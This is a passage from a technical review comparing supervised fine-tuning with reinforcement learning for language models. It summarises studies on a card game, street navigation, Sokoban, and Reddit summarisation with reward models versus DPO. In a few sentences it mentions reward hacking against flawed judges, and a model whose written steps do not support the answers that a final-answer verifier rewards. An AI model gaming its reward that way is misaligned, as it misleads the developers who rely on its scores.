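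Demonstrations can also supply the first success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the model's limit, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies RL. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The result supports Yue and colleagues' view of the RL recipes they tested, but also shows that developers can avoid the narrowing.

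In 2026, AI systems also solved open problems in mathematics, for which no demonstration of a solution existed. Developers generally train such systems with both SFT and RL, so we cannot credit these results to RL alone.

### SFT as preparation for RL

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has a 28% chance of containing at least one success for GRPO to learn from. GRPO gets no successes from problems the model never solves. SFT before RL can therefore help by getting the model to solve such problems occasionally, but it can also do harm if it makes the model's answers too uniform.

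Kang et al. (2026), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that choosing the fine-tuned model with the highest score can be a mistake when RL will follow. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after RL. High scores after SFT often reflected simple or uniform training data. Some models that SFT had improved ended up substantially worse after RL than a base model trained with RL alone.

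For the same SFT budget, models trained only on short examples could score higher before RL than models trained on examples of varied length, but they often did worse after RL. In most experiments, training twice on half the examples gave better results than training once on all of them, both before and after RL.

Two other measures, the loss on held-out reasoning examples and pass@k for large k, predicted the final result much better than the score after SFT did. Pass@k is a sensible predictor because it counts problems that the model solves only occasionally, and RL can improve the model most on those.

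The content of the demonstrations also matters, especially when the reward is poor. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried RL with as few as eight problems, with wrong answer keys, and with rewards based on the model's own outputs instead of a verifier. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters nearly reached its highest training reward after 55 updates on eight mathematics problems. By then, its score on the MATH-500 benchmark had risen 10.8 points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had seen far more mathematics in pretraining, took 302 updates and gained 29.7 points.

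The Llama model was memorising answers. It produced varied solutions, but the steps it wrote often did not support its conclusions. A verifier that checks only the final answer rewards such a solution as much as a sound one.

Rahman and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama base model before RL on demonstrations that included either explicit reasoning or only the final solutions, using the same prompts for both. After fine-tuning on explicit reasoning, the model's steps supported its answers better, and it generalised in all three settings, which it did not do after fine-tuning on the solutions alone. More pretraining on mathematics strengthened the effect of the reasoning demonstrations but could not replace them.

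Rahman and colleagues say that SFT on reasoning traces is necessary under weak supervision, but their evidence comes from a model with little relevant pretraining. The Qwen models generalised in mathematics and science from eight problems without this SFT. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, Qwen also reached its highest reward quickly and needed more problems to generalise.

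## The card game and the street map: the test behind "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

DeepSeek mainly measured how many problems a model could solve after each kind of training. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a model on each of two tasks, a card game and street navigation, under one rule and then tested it under a different one. RL improved the model's performance under the new rule, while further SFT nearly eliminated it. A re-run later that year traced much of SFT's failure to training data in which the rule never changed.

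### A card game with two rules

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each card's number exactly once and comes to 24. The prompt states what the face cards are worth. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the changed-rule test.

Suppose the cards are J, 2, 4 and 8. If the jack is worth 10, the model can add the cards to get 10 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 24. If the jack is worth 11, the sum is 25, so the model needs a different equation, such as 8 × (11 − 2 × 4) = 24.

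The new rule therefore tests two abilities. The model has to use the jack's value from the prompt instead of the one it learned in training, and then do unfamiliar arithmetic, because no training hand contained a number above 10. Every hand in the changed-rule test had at least one face card. About a third of randomly dealt hands have none, and the rule change would not affect them.

A verifier checks each equation. If the equation is wrong, the model sees its earlier answers and the verifier's messages and tries again, up to five rounds. In RL, a correct equation earns 5 points. The model loses 1 point for a legal equation with the wrong total, 2 points for an equation with a number that is not on the cards, and 3 points for any other illegal equation. The verifier applies the old rule throughout training, so the model gets no practice with a jack worth 11 in either SFT or RL.

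### Street navigation with two vocabularies

The navigation task, V-IRL, uses street views of real cities. The model follows written directions, choosing one action at a time. In training, it had to name each turn by compass direction, such as "northwest". In the changed-rule test, its only options for turning were left, right, slightly left and slightly right.

The written directions often give a turn both as left or right and as a compass direction, as in "turn right to face north". The model can then obey the new rule just by picking a different word from the prompt. The navigation test therefore mostly tests whether the model follows the prompt, whereas the card game also requires new arithmetic.

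Both tasks have a text version and an image version. The images allow a second kind of test, in which the rule stays the same but the appearance changes. For the card game, Chu and colleagues trained the model on black suits and tested it on red ones. For navigation, they trained it on routes in New York and tested it on 18 routes in nine cities around the world.

### Equal computing, unequal data

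Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model from Meta. They first gave it some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint (a saved version of the model) in two separate runs, one with more SFT and one with RL. For RL they used PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies.

They compared the runs at equal amounts of computing. Training a model with N parameters on one token takes about 6N arithmetic operations, and processing a token while generating rollouts takes about 2N. For the card game, they estimated six rollout tokens for every token of RL training:

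- SFT: 6N operations per training token
- RL: 6N + 6 × 2N = 18N operations per training token

With equal compute, SFT could train on three times as many tokens as RL in the card game. For navigation, the estimate was 5.1 rollout tokens per training token, which makes the ratio 2.7.

However, the two runs received different information. The SFT demonstrations were expert answers that were right on the first attempt. In RL, the model also learned from its own wrong answers, the verifier's comments on them, and its attempts to correct them. The test also allowed repeated attempts, so it was more like the RL training than the SFT training.

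### What happened when the rule changed

These are the results under the new rule:

| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

For the card game, the figures are the share of hands the model solved within the permitted attempts. For navigation, they are the share of individual steps it got right, a much easier standard than finishing a route. If errors were independent, a model that got 91.8% of steps right would complete a ten-step route about 43% of the time. With images, neither method ever completed more than 1% of routes under the new rule.

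The fall to 1.3% in text navigation seems odd, since walking forward is the same action under both rules. Chu and colleagues print a failed run in which the route begins with a turn and the run ends when the model gets that turn wrong. A model that still names turns in the old vocabulary may therefore rarely reach a step where it should walk forward. If so, the 1.3% is little evidence of how well it would handle the rest of a route.

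The harm from SFT is much clearer than the benefit from RL, at least in the card game. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same model, using 234 test hands. On a test of that size, the RL gain of 3.5 points in the text version would have a standard error of about 3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. SFT's loss of 8.1 points would be more than three times its standard error. The RL gain is more convincing because it appeared in all four versions, but the model still failed on 85% of the hands.

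### Red cards and other cities

RL's advantage was larger when only the appearance changed:

| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The navigation test has 18 routes, so the figures correspond to 3 completed routes at baseline, 2 after SFT and 14 after RL. SFT's loss of one route is not evidence of a decline. RL's gain of 11 routes is hard to dismiss as chance, and its score also beat the previous best result on this benchmark, 44%.

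In the card game with images, RL made the model better at reading the cards, and SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues describe the improvement as a by-product of RL's ability to generalise, but their reward deducted 1.5 points whenever the model misread the cards, so RL trained this skill directly. The SFT loss treats the tokens that name the cards like all the others, and they are a small part of each answer. The researchers suggest that SFT may therefore have overfitted to the reasoning tokens.

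SFT also did badly on the image version under the original rule. The researchers tried ten more SFT runs with different learning rates and with parts of the model frozen, but none showed a rising trend beyond 30%. The image version is therefore a poor test of how well learning carries over, because it compares a method that learned the task with one that largely did not.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes another reason for RL's advantage in models that process images. RL learns little from prompts on which all rollouts get the same score, so it concentrates on examples of medium difficulty, while SFT trains on all of them. If this is right, a developer could get some of the same benefit by choosing SFT examples by difficulty.

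### The value of trying again

Chu and colleagues also varied the number of attempts in RL on the text card game, keeping the amount of computing the same. Accuracy under the new rule improved by these amounts:

| Attempts allowed | Improvement in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 5.99 |

With a single attempt, RL barely helped. Its benefit under the new rule seems to have depended on learning to use the verifier's feedback, though some of the increase may come from having more chances to get a hand right.

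SFT may therefore have done badly because its demonstrations never showed an answer being corrected. Chu and colleagues tested this by running SFT on examples that included mistakes and the verifier's messages, but performance under the new rule still fell. They concluded that the memorisation comes from "the fundamental nature of SFT training rather than the SFT data". Their experiment does not support such a broad conclusion, because it added mistakes to the examples but, as far as the description shows, kept the face cards' values the same.

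### When RL did not help

The researchers tried RL on the text card game without SFT first, and every run failed. The base model wrote long, unstructured answers, and the verifier could not extract an equation from them. In one case the model began writing a Python program to search for a solution and ran out of space. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without SFT, but started from a much larger base model.

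RL also failed to rescue a model that had received too much SFT. In navigation with images, the researchers started RL from a checkpoint that got fewer than 1% of steps right under the new rule, and its accuracy did not recover. An overfitted model still answered "northwest" when it was told to turn right to face northwest and the only turns allowed were left and right. This is understandable, since RL continued to reward compass directions.

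Jin and colleagues looked more closely at how the outcome depends on the starting checkpoint by saving many checkpoints during SFT on the card game and running RL from a range of them. During SFT, accuracy under the new rule peaked early, reaching 17.5% at checkpoint 140, then fell while accuracy under the old rule kept rising. RL recovered some of the lost accuracy, but only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, and it rarely exceeded the SFT peak.

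They conclude that "SFT forgets, RL recovers". The comparison that produced the original slogan had started after much of the decline, so it made RL look like the source of an ability that the model had already had. Stopping SFT early is not an equally good solution, though. A developer who watches only the loss on the old rule would miss the peak, because that loss keeps falling. The model has also learned much less of the task by then, as their results for Qwen-2.5-7B show:

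| Qwen-2.5-7B | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| SFT to checkpoint 100 | 20.1% | 19.7% |
| SFT to checkpoint 800 | 46.6% | 14.1% |
| SFT to checkpoint 800, then RL | 47.7% | 19.7% |

SFT followed by RL matched the best early checkpoint under the new rule and was more than twice as accurate under the old one.

### Still playing by the old rule

A model can fail under a new rule either because it can't solve the new problem or because it ignores the rule. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) set out to separate these causes. They repeated the card game in text with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and replaced the navigation task with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back.

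The Sokoban demonstrations covered grids of 6 × 6 squares with one box, and always used the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompts used different names for the commands, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. For the card game, Lin and colleagues added rules under which all face cards count as 5 or as 7, so the model had to reinterpret the cards but not calculate with larger numbers.

They then measured validity, which is whether an answer obeys the stated rule, even if it doesn't solve the problem. In Sokoban, an answer is valid if it uses one of the permitted commands. In the card game, it is valid if it gives the face cards their stated value and contains a legal equation. Validity was high at the start of SFT and then dropped rapidly, except for Qwen in the card game, where it stayed at a moderate level.

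To find out what the models were doing instead, the researchers built "fake environments", where the prompt states a new rule but the verifier scores answers by the old one. Suppose the cards are J, 2, 4 and 8 again, and the prompt says the jack is worth 5. The verifier rejects an answer that follows the prompt, such as 8 × (5 − 4 ÷ 2) = 24, and gives full marks to 10 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 24, which ignores it.

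After SFT, Qwen solved 93% of Sokoban puzzles in the fake environment and Llama solved 90%. When the verifier applied the rule in the prompt, both scored zero. In the card game, Llama solved 68% of hands in the fake environment, close to its 71% in the ordinary game. The models had kept their skill at the task but were still applying the old rule.

Lin and colleagues call this the frozen-prompt hypothesis. Every training prompt stated the same rule, so the model could reach a low loss while ignoring it. Only the cards or the positions of the boxes helped it predict the answer. The SFT loss did not penalise the model for losing the link between the stated rule and the answer, and the model gradually lost that link with further training.

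The hypothesis does not explain every result. Qwen scored only 1% in the fake card game, so it was not simply playing by the old rule. Yet its success rate fell from 61% when face cards were worth 10 to 23% when they were worth 5.

### Varying the prompt

If an unchanging prompt causes the problem, varying the prompt should solve it. For each Sokoban demonstration, Lin and colleagues picked four random words as names for the directions and stated their meanings in the prompt. For the card game, they used several sets of values for the face cards, such as 8 for all three, or 7, 8 and 9. They left the SFT loss unchanged.

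| Test | Qwen, one prompt | Qwen, varied prompts | Llama, one prompt | Llama, varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, original commands | 98% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| Sokoban, numbers as commands | 0% | 89% | 0% | 91% |
| Cards, J = Q = K = 10 | 61% | 78% | 71% | 82% |
| Cards, J = Q = K = 5 | 23% | 71% | 0% | 64% |
| Cards, J = 11, Q = 12, K = 13 | 6% | 7% | 0% | 6% |

Varied prompts almost completely solved the problem of renamed commands and greatly reduced that of revalued cards. Success in the fake environments fell to zero, as we would expect if the models had begun to follow the prompt.

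The last row, however, is the rule change from the original experiment, and here varied prompts made almost no difference. Lin and colleagues write that they effectively resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported, but this is true only of failures to follow instructions. When a face card counts as 5, the hand contains only numbers the model knows from training. With numbers above 10, the model must also work out equations it has not seen.

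The researchers also tried to preserve instruction-following by penalising SFT for moving the model's parameters away from their starting values. With the strongest penalty, Llama's success rate with numbers as Sokoban commands rose from 0% to 62%, but its success rate with the original commands fell from 92% to 77%. In the ordinary card game, it fell from 71% to 15%. The penalty preserved the model's ability to follow prompts but also prevented it from learning the task properly.

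### Adding chains of thought

The demonstrations so far contained only answers. Lin and colleagues next ran SFT on demonstrations that included a chain of thought, and tested the models on harder problems as well as new rules. The table gives the results for Qwen:

| Test | Answers only | Varied prompts | Chains of thought | Both | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, J = 11, Q = 12, K = 13 | 6% | 7% | 86% | 89% | 80% |
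| Cards, with a number from 14 to 19 | 2% | 3% | 80% | 84% | 69% |
| Five cards instead of four | 0% | 1% | 26% | 29% | 22% |
| Sokoban, random symbols as commands | 0% | 84% | 22% | 100% | 55% |
| Sokoban, two boxes | 35% | 33% | 57% | 58% | 36% |
| Sokoban, 10 × 10 grid and two boxes | 19% | 9% | 28% | 40% | 10% |

Chains of thought accounted for nearly all the improvement on the card game's original rule change, while varied prompts mattered more for renamed commands in Sokoban. SFT with both beat RL on every test in the table. The results for Llama were similar, except that RL did better with five cards, solving 37% of hands compared with 23% for SFT. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that training on long chains of thought from Countdown, another arithmetic game, improved results in other domains.

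SFT's success here still depended on RL. To produce the chains of thought, Lin and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B, a newer model, with RL on the same two tasks, then collected its correct answers by rejection sampling. As with the small models that imitated DeepSeek-R1, the model trained with SFT learned a method that another model had developed through RL. The experiment shows that SFT can teach such a method in a form that carries over to new rules, but not that a developer could have obtained equally good demonstrations without RL.

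The comparison also favours SFT in other ways. The RL runs apparently used only the original prompts, so the fairest comparison is with SFT on chains of thought alone. This narrows SFT's lead on the original card-game rule change, where SFT scores 86% to RL's 80% for Qwen, and 86% to 76% for Llama. In Sokoban, RL brought Llama to only 43% on the puzzles it had trained on, so that run was probably far from the best RL could do. The researchers also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves. A developer who doesn't know the future rule could not do this, and it especially helps a method whose scores rise and then collapse.

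### How much of the slogan survives

Models can also keep following an old instruction in less artificial tasks. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes a model trained with SFT to detect harmful text. When a new prompt asked whether the user was French, the model still answered "yes" to the kinds of harm it had seen in training, although it would have answered correctly before SFT. Adding general instruction-following examples to the training data reduced the problem, and developers can do this without guessing which instruction will change.

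RL only partly protects against losing accuracy when the rules change. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) trained models to look at a finished board game and name the winner, either under the usual rule or under its reverse, where three in a row at tic-tac-toe loses. Both SFT and RL improved accuracy under the rule used in training and lowered it under the opposite rule, though RL lowered it less. When Alam trained models on two games under both rules, both methods improved results on two other games. RL did better under the usual rules and SFT under the reversed ones.

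Chu and colleagues showed that a long run of SFT on bare answers, all under one rule, can make a model ignore a new rule in its prompt. RL from the same checkpoint can avoid this with the same amount of compute and without seeing the new rule during training. That is an advantage for a developer who cannot foresee what will change. But their explanation that SFT itself is at fault is weak, because Lin and colleagues removed most of the failure by changing only the demonstrations.

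The experiment also did not show that SFT merely memorises. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as the ability to produce near-exact copies of training examples, which a low score under a new rule does not measure. The card game is also a poor test for memorisation. There are only 1,820 combinations of four card ranks, ignoring order and suits, so the dataset of 800,000 demonstrations contains each combination more than 400 times on average. A model trained on the whole dataset could therefore do well under the old rule either by learning arithmetic or by remembering answers.

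Sokoban gives a clearer indication. After SFT on answers alone, using only 6 × 6 grids, Qwen solved 64% of one-box puzzles on 10 × 10 grids. It had learned something about the game beyond its examples, even though it failed when the prompt used another name for "up".

In both games, the researchers knew in advance which part of the prompt would change and could vary it. With ordinary training data, what to vary is not as clear, and the amount of data may also matter. Hou and colleagues found that SFT on real mathematics problems carried over to other subjects about as well as RL when it trained on as many answers as RL did.

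## Summarising Reddit posts: when judging is easier to learn than writing

In the card game and street navigation tasks, a program scored every answer by applying the rules exactly, so RL used information that the demonstrations did not contain. By contrast, a reward model trained on people's judgements learns about good answers only from a dataset of comparisons, and a developer could fit the language model to those comparisons directly, for example with DPO. Swamy and colleagues ask why training a reward model first and then using RL nevertheless tends to work better.

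The puzzle rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that processing a dataset cannot add to what it reveals about people's preferences. Training a reward model is one way of processing the comparisons, so it can lose information about those preferences but cannot add any. Sampling new answers and scoring them with the reward model adds none either, because no person judges the new answers.

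Swamy and colleagues compared two kinds of preference training in their experiments. In offline training, the model learns from a fixed set of compared answers, while in online training it writes new answers and a reward model scores them. The experiments didn't compare SFT with RL, and the extension to SFT is theoretical.

### Why the two routes should agree

Both routes use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns scores into preferences. If r(y) is the score of answer y, then

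P(y₁ is preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the direct route and the detour end at the same policy. In the simplest version, without a reference model, the argument has four steps:

1. The direct route uses the policy's own log-probability as the score, r(y) = log π(y), and picks the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable.
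2. The detour starts by picking a separate scoring function that makes the same preferences most probable.
3. If the reward model can express exactly the scoring functions that policies can, these are the same problem. The best score is then log π̂(y), where π̂ is the policy that the direct route finds.
4. RL maximises the average score, here with a bonus for varied answers in place of the KL penalty, so the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). Since exp(log π̂(y)) is π̂(y), RL returns the policy from the direct route.

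Suppose a post has only two possible summaries, A and B, and people prefer A in three comparisons out of four. The reward model learns a score difference of log 3, or about 1.1, because the logistic function σ(1.1) is about 0.75. RL then makes A three times as probable as B, so their probabilities are 75% and 25%. Fitting the policy directly to the comparisons gives the same probabilities.

A version of the proof covers DPO with its reference model, provided that the language model can represent the ideal policy. For demonstrations, Swamy and colleagues prove a related result about SPIN, a method that treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In a simplified form of SPIN, pushing down the model's own answers has no effect on average, which leaves only the SFT update. Training pushes each answer down in proportion to how often the model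 writes it, and because the probabilities must still add up to one, these pushes cancel out.

The assumption of equal expressiveness looks reasonable, because developers usually build a reward model by taking the language model and replacing its last layer, which outputs a probability for every token, with one that outputs a single number. According to Swamy and colleagues, the proof fails in practice because training is more likely to find some functions in the shared set than others. With limited data, a neural network tends to learn a simple function that fits, and a simple function for judging text may correspond to a complicated one for writing it.

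### Ten points between offline and online

Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. They used open Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They first ran SFT on about 117,000 summaries, then trained on about 93,000 human comparisons.

The experiment held almost everything else fixed. Offline and online training started from the same SFT checkpoint, used DPO with the same settings and took the same number of update steps. The reward model also started from that checkpoint and learned from the same comparisons. For online training, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. The model wrote all its summaries in one batch before the updates began, so this was a mild form of on-policy training.

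GPT-4o then judged summaries of 600 unseen posts. Online training had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline training, and the difference stayed about the same when the researchers cut the number of comparisons. The standard error of each win rate is at most about 2 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A model that had already been through offline DPO also improved more from a round of online training than from a second pass of offline DPO, although the online round used no new human judgements.

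### The rival explanations

One suggested explanation for the gap is that offline DPO does a poor job of keeping the model close to its reference, since it trains only on the answers in the dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes. But both arms of their experiment used the same penalty, and earlier researchers who added an explicit KL penalty to DPO closed only part of the gap.

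On-policy samples might also make a good policy easier to find without adding information, just as an extra correct digit makes a Sudoku easier even if the printed digits already determine the solution. If so, more samples should help more. The researchers nearly tripled the training set by having the model summarise further posts and the reward model rank the summaries, but the win rate barely rose.

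A third possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset, in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the winners. A round of online training still improved the model that had been trained with offline DPO.

In the same experiment, online training that started from the SFT model only matched offline DPO, which fits Swamy and colleagues' conclusion less well. They find this unsurprising, because both methods trained on the SFT model's summaries and differed only in who labelled them. In the main experiment, however, the same online procedure had won by at least ten points, so much of that lead may have come from training on the model's own summaries instead of other models'. The change of labeller makes the two experiments hard to compare, but on-policy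 data probably matters more than Swamy and colleagues suggest.

Finally, reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar answers. To test this, the researchers compared an ordinary reward model with two scoring methods based on a policy: its plain log-probabilities, and the ratio to the reference model that DPO uses. The reward model was the most accurate and the DPO ratio the least, and the order was the same when they were used to pick the best of many new summaries. But the reward model was also more accurate on familiar kinds of summary, and all three methods learned from the same comparisons, so its better generalisation is part of what needs explaining.

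### Checking a Sudoku and solving one

To check a completed Sudoku, you confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. Solving one means finding about fifty missing digits that pass all 27 checks at once. The rule for checking is also much shorter than any good method for solving. Computer scientists call this difference between checking and solving a generation-verification gap.

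Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A judge only has to score a finished summary, while a writer needs the right probability for every next word, which depends on all the ways the summary could continue. Suppose a post has four possible summaries, two starting with "She" and two with "My". The reward model gives one of the "She" summaries a score of log 3 and the others zero. The best policy then weights the four summaries 3, 1, 1 and 1, so it starts with "She" four times in six. Even the first word's probability depends on the scores of all four summaries, and a real post has far more possible summaries.

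On this account, the comparisons are enough to learn a simple judge fairly well. RL then uses computation to train a writer that scores highly with that judge, but adds no information about what people want. This procedure searches only among writers that are best for some simple judge, whereas offline training searches among all writers.

Some direct evidence suggests that summaries are easy to judge. A reward model much smaller than the model that wrote the summaries picked the best of many about as well as a reward model of the same size as the writing model, and a much larger reward model was no better.

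### Narrowing the gap

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways.

The first test made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries. GPT-4o supplied the training pairs and the judgements. A round of online training after offline DPO now raised the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point, which is about one standard error of the difference with 6,000 test posts.

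They then made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which essentially counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with one particular human summary. An exact judge would need that human summary for every post, and anyone who had it could get a perfect score by copying it. Online training brought no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the model could still improve.

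Answer length could also explain the result of the two-word test. Shorter answers leave less room for errors to build up, so training on the model's own text would have less to correct. The ROUGE-L test avoids this problem, but a reward model can hardly predict the wording of a human summary it has no access to, so online training may have failed there simply because the reward model was inaccurate. The two results support the hypothesis but don't establish that the gap is the cause.

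### How far a fixed number of comparisons goes

Developers pay for every comparison, and the same number of comparisons can determine a simple judge more precisely than a complex writer. With unlimited comparisons, this difference should disappear, because the data would settle what to write in every situation. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of this with up to 93,000 comparisons. They suggest that the judge may become more complex as the data grows but remain simpler than the writer. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

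Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, put a figure on the saving in an artificial task with two-token answers. Quality depends on only k of d features, and the developer has n comparisons. The error in the estimated reward is then roughly

- k · log(d) / n for a separate reward model
- d / n for DPO

With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, k · log(d) is about 69, compared with 1,000 for d. Leaving out constants, DPO therefore needs about 14 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. A policy's token probabilities depend on both the reward and what the base model is likely to write next, so they can depend on all 1,000 features even when the reward depends on only 10.

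The proof is weaker support than the formula suggests, because the faster rate requires an exact search for the features that matter, which is impractical when there are many. Shi and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a practical method, but it is no better than DPO's when there is enough data for their lower limit for DPO to apply. Their experiment with GPT-2 is more encouraging. With 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons, a separate reward model judged better than DPO did, particularly when data was scarce.

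### Judging without being able to write

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this explanation. They agree that judging with a policy's log-probabilities usually works less well than using a separate reward model, but deny that the difficulty of writing is the reason.

The test case is the Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Such a route is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A Pythia model with a billion parameters was trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes. When used as a judge, the model picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more often than a separate reward model (98.0%), but it never wrote a valid route itself.

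A policy can give valid routes a high score and still rarely write one, because its score for an answer depends on how much training has changed the answer's probability. If the original model would write a valid route once in a billion attempts and training makes this a hundred times as likely, valid routes get a high score, but the model would still write one only once in ten million attempts.

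Razin and colleagues blame the policy's reliance on particular words. In one experiment, the preferred answers expressed agreement with a statement and the rejected ones disagreement. Both kinds of judge were perfect on the original wordings. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the reward model stayed perfect and the policy fell to about 2%. It had evidently learned the phrases and not their meaning. Results on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat comparisons, were less extreme:

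| Test answers | Separate reward model | Policy as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row matters for a developer whose users ask about new subjects, since a separate reward model is not always the better judge.

These results weaken one of Swamy and colleagues' arguments, because a policy can be a poor judge for reasons unrelated to how hard writing is. They do not refute the main hypothesis. Razin and colleagues accept that the gap in difficulty between judging and writing may explain why RL produces better writers than DPO. A model that can recognise valid routes but not produce any is a clear example of such a gap.

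### Separating the judge from the new answers

Unlike offline DPO, online training uses both a separate judge and new answers written by the model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, added the judge without the new answers. They trained a reward model on the comparisons, had it estimate the probability that people would prefer one answer to the other in each existing pair, and used these probabilities as targets for offline training.

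They used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on conversations, with a larger reward model standing in for people's true preferences. The table gives the average win rate against the SFT model's answers and the preferred answers in the dataset. The last two columns come from runs in which they deliberately reversed some of the labels.

| Training | No labels reversed | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
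|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Offline, with the judge's probabilities | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Online DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

When no labels were reversed, the judge alone closed half of the gap between offline and online DPO. The new answers presumably account for the rest, though part of it may remain because some of the judge's knowledge was lost when it was passed on. The judge and the new answers together explain the results on Reddit posts better than either does alone.

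Zhang and colleagues also found a sign that the reward model is a simpler learner than the policy. When they assigned preference labels at random, the policy could memorise all of them, but a reward model built on the same network could not.

### Flawed judges

The last column of the table shows the danger of relying on a judge. With 45% of the labels reversed, the comparisons contained little information, and three rounds of online training left the model far worse than it had been after SFT. Offline DPO, which did not keep generating new answers to suit a mistaken judge, left the model slightly better, with a win rate of 52.1% against the SFT model's answers. Reward hacking remains a risk even when the labels are correct.

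Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by restricting one model at a time. When the reward model could represent the true preferences but the policy was limited, training a reward model first did better than DPO. When the reward model was too limited and the policy was not, DPO did better, because the information lost by going through the reward model outweighed any benefit. A judge trained on one kind of answer may also fail on another. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), online training with a small policy model as judge did substantially worse than with a dedicated reward model. The stronger model's new answers differed from those the small judge had learned from.

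Some preferences do not fit any single score. Suppose three people rank three summaries as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model that gives each summary one number has to get at least one of these majorities wrong. Swamy and colleagues suggest using judges that compare two answers directly instead of scoring each one.

### From comparisons back to demonstrations

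Swamy and colleagues argue that their reasoning also applies to SFT. A developer could train a judge to recognise what makes an expert's answers better than the model's own, then use RL to train the model to write answers that the judge rates highly. They cite several studies in which such methods beat plain SFT, but they did not test one themselves.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) comes close to comparing a judge with a set of demonstrations. RL with a 20-billion-parameter verifier produced a model that followed instructions better than one trained by SFT on answers from a 120-billion-parameter model. This suggests that the weaker model's judgements were more useful for training than the stronger model's answers, but the RL model also practised on its own answers, which may explain part of the improvement. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies the idea to writing that no program can check, using a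 model's comparisons between answers as the reward. The trained model's win rate over its base model rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. The gap between judging and writing may grow with model size, although larger models could also benefit for other reasons.

The advantage is hard to find when the reward only measures closeness to a reference answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) has a model write a chain of thought and rewards it according to the probability it then gives to the reference answer. On tasks with long answers that cannot be checked, this did about as well as SFT on the reference answers. As with ROUGE-L, the reward added little information beyond what the reference text already contained.

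An accurate judge also helps little if the model rarely writes anything worth rewarding. Sagtani and Garg built 1,877 artificial problems about diagnosing failures in AI training, with a program that awards partial credit (*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026). On the harder problems, the base model scored 0.311. SFT on 1,200 demonstrations raised this to 0.785, while 15 updates of GRPO alone left it at 0.314. Fifteen updates is a very short run, and Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiments needed hundreds before RL succeeded. But RL after SFT also brought only modest gains on unfamiliar problems. The fine-tuned model tended to make the same mistake in every attempt, which probably left GRPO with few differences in reward to learn from.

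## Sorting digits into odd and even: why reinforcement learning forgets less

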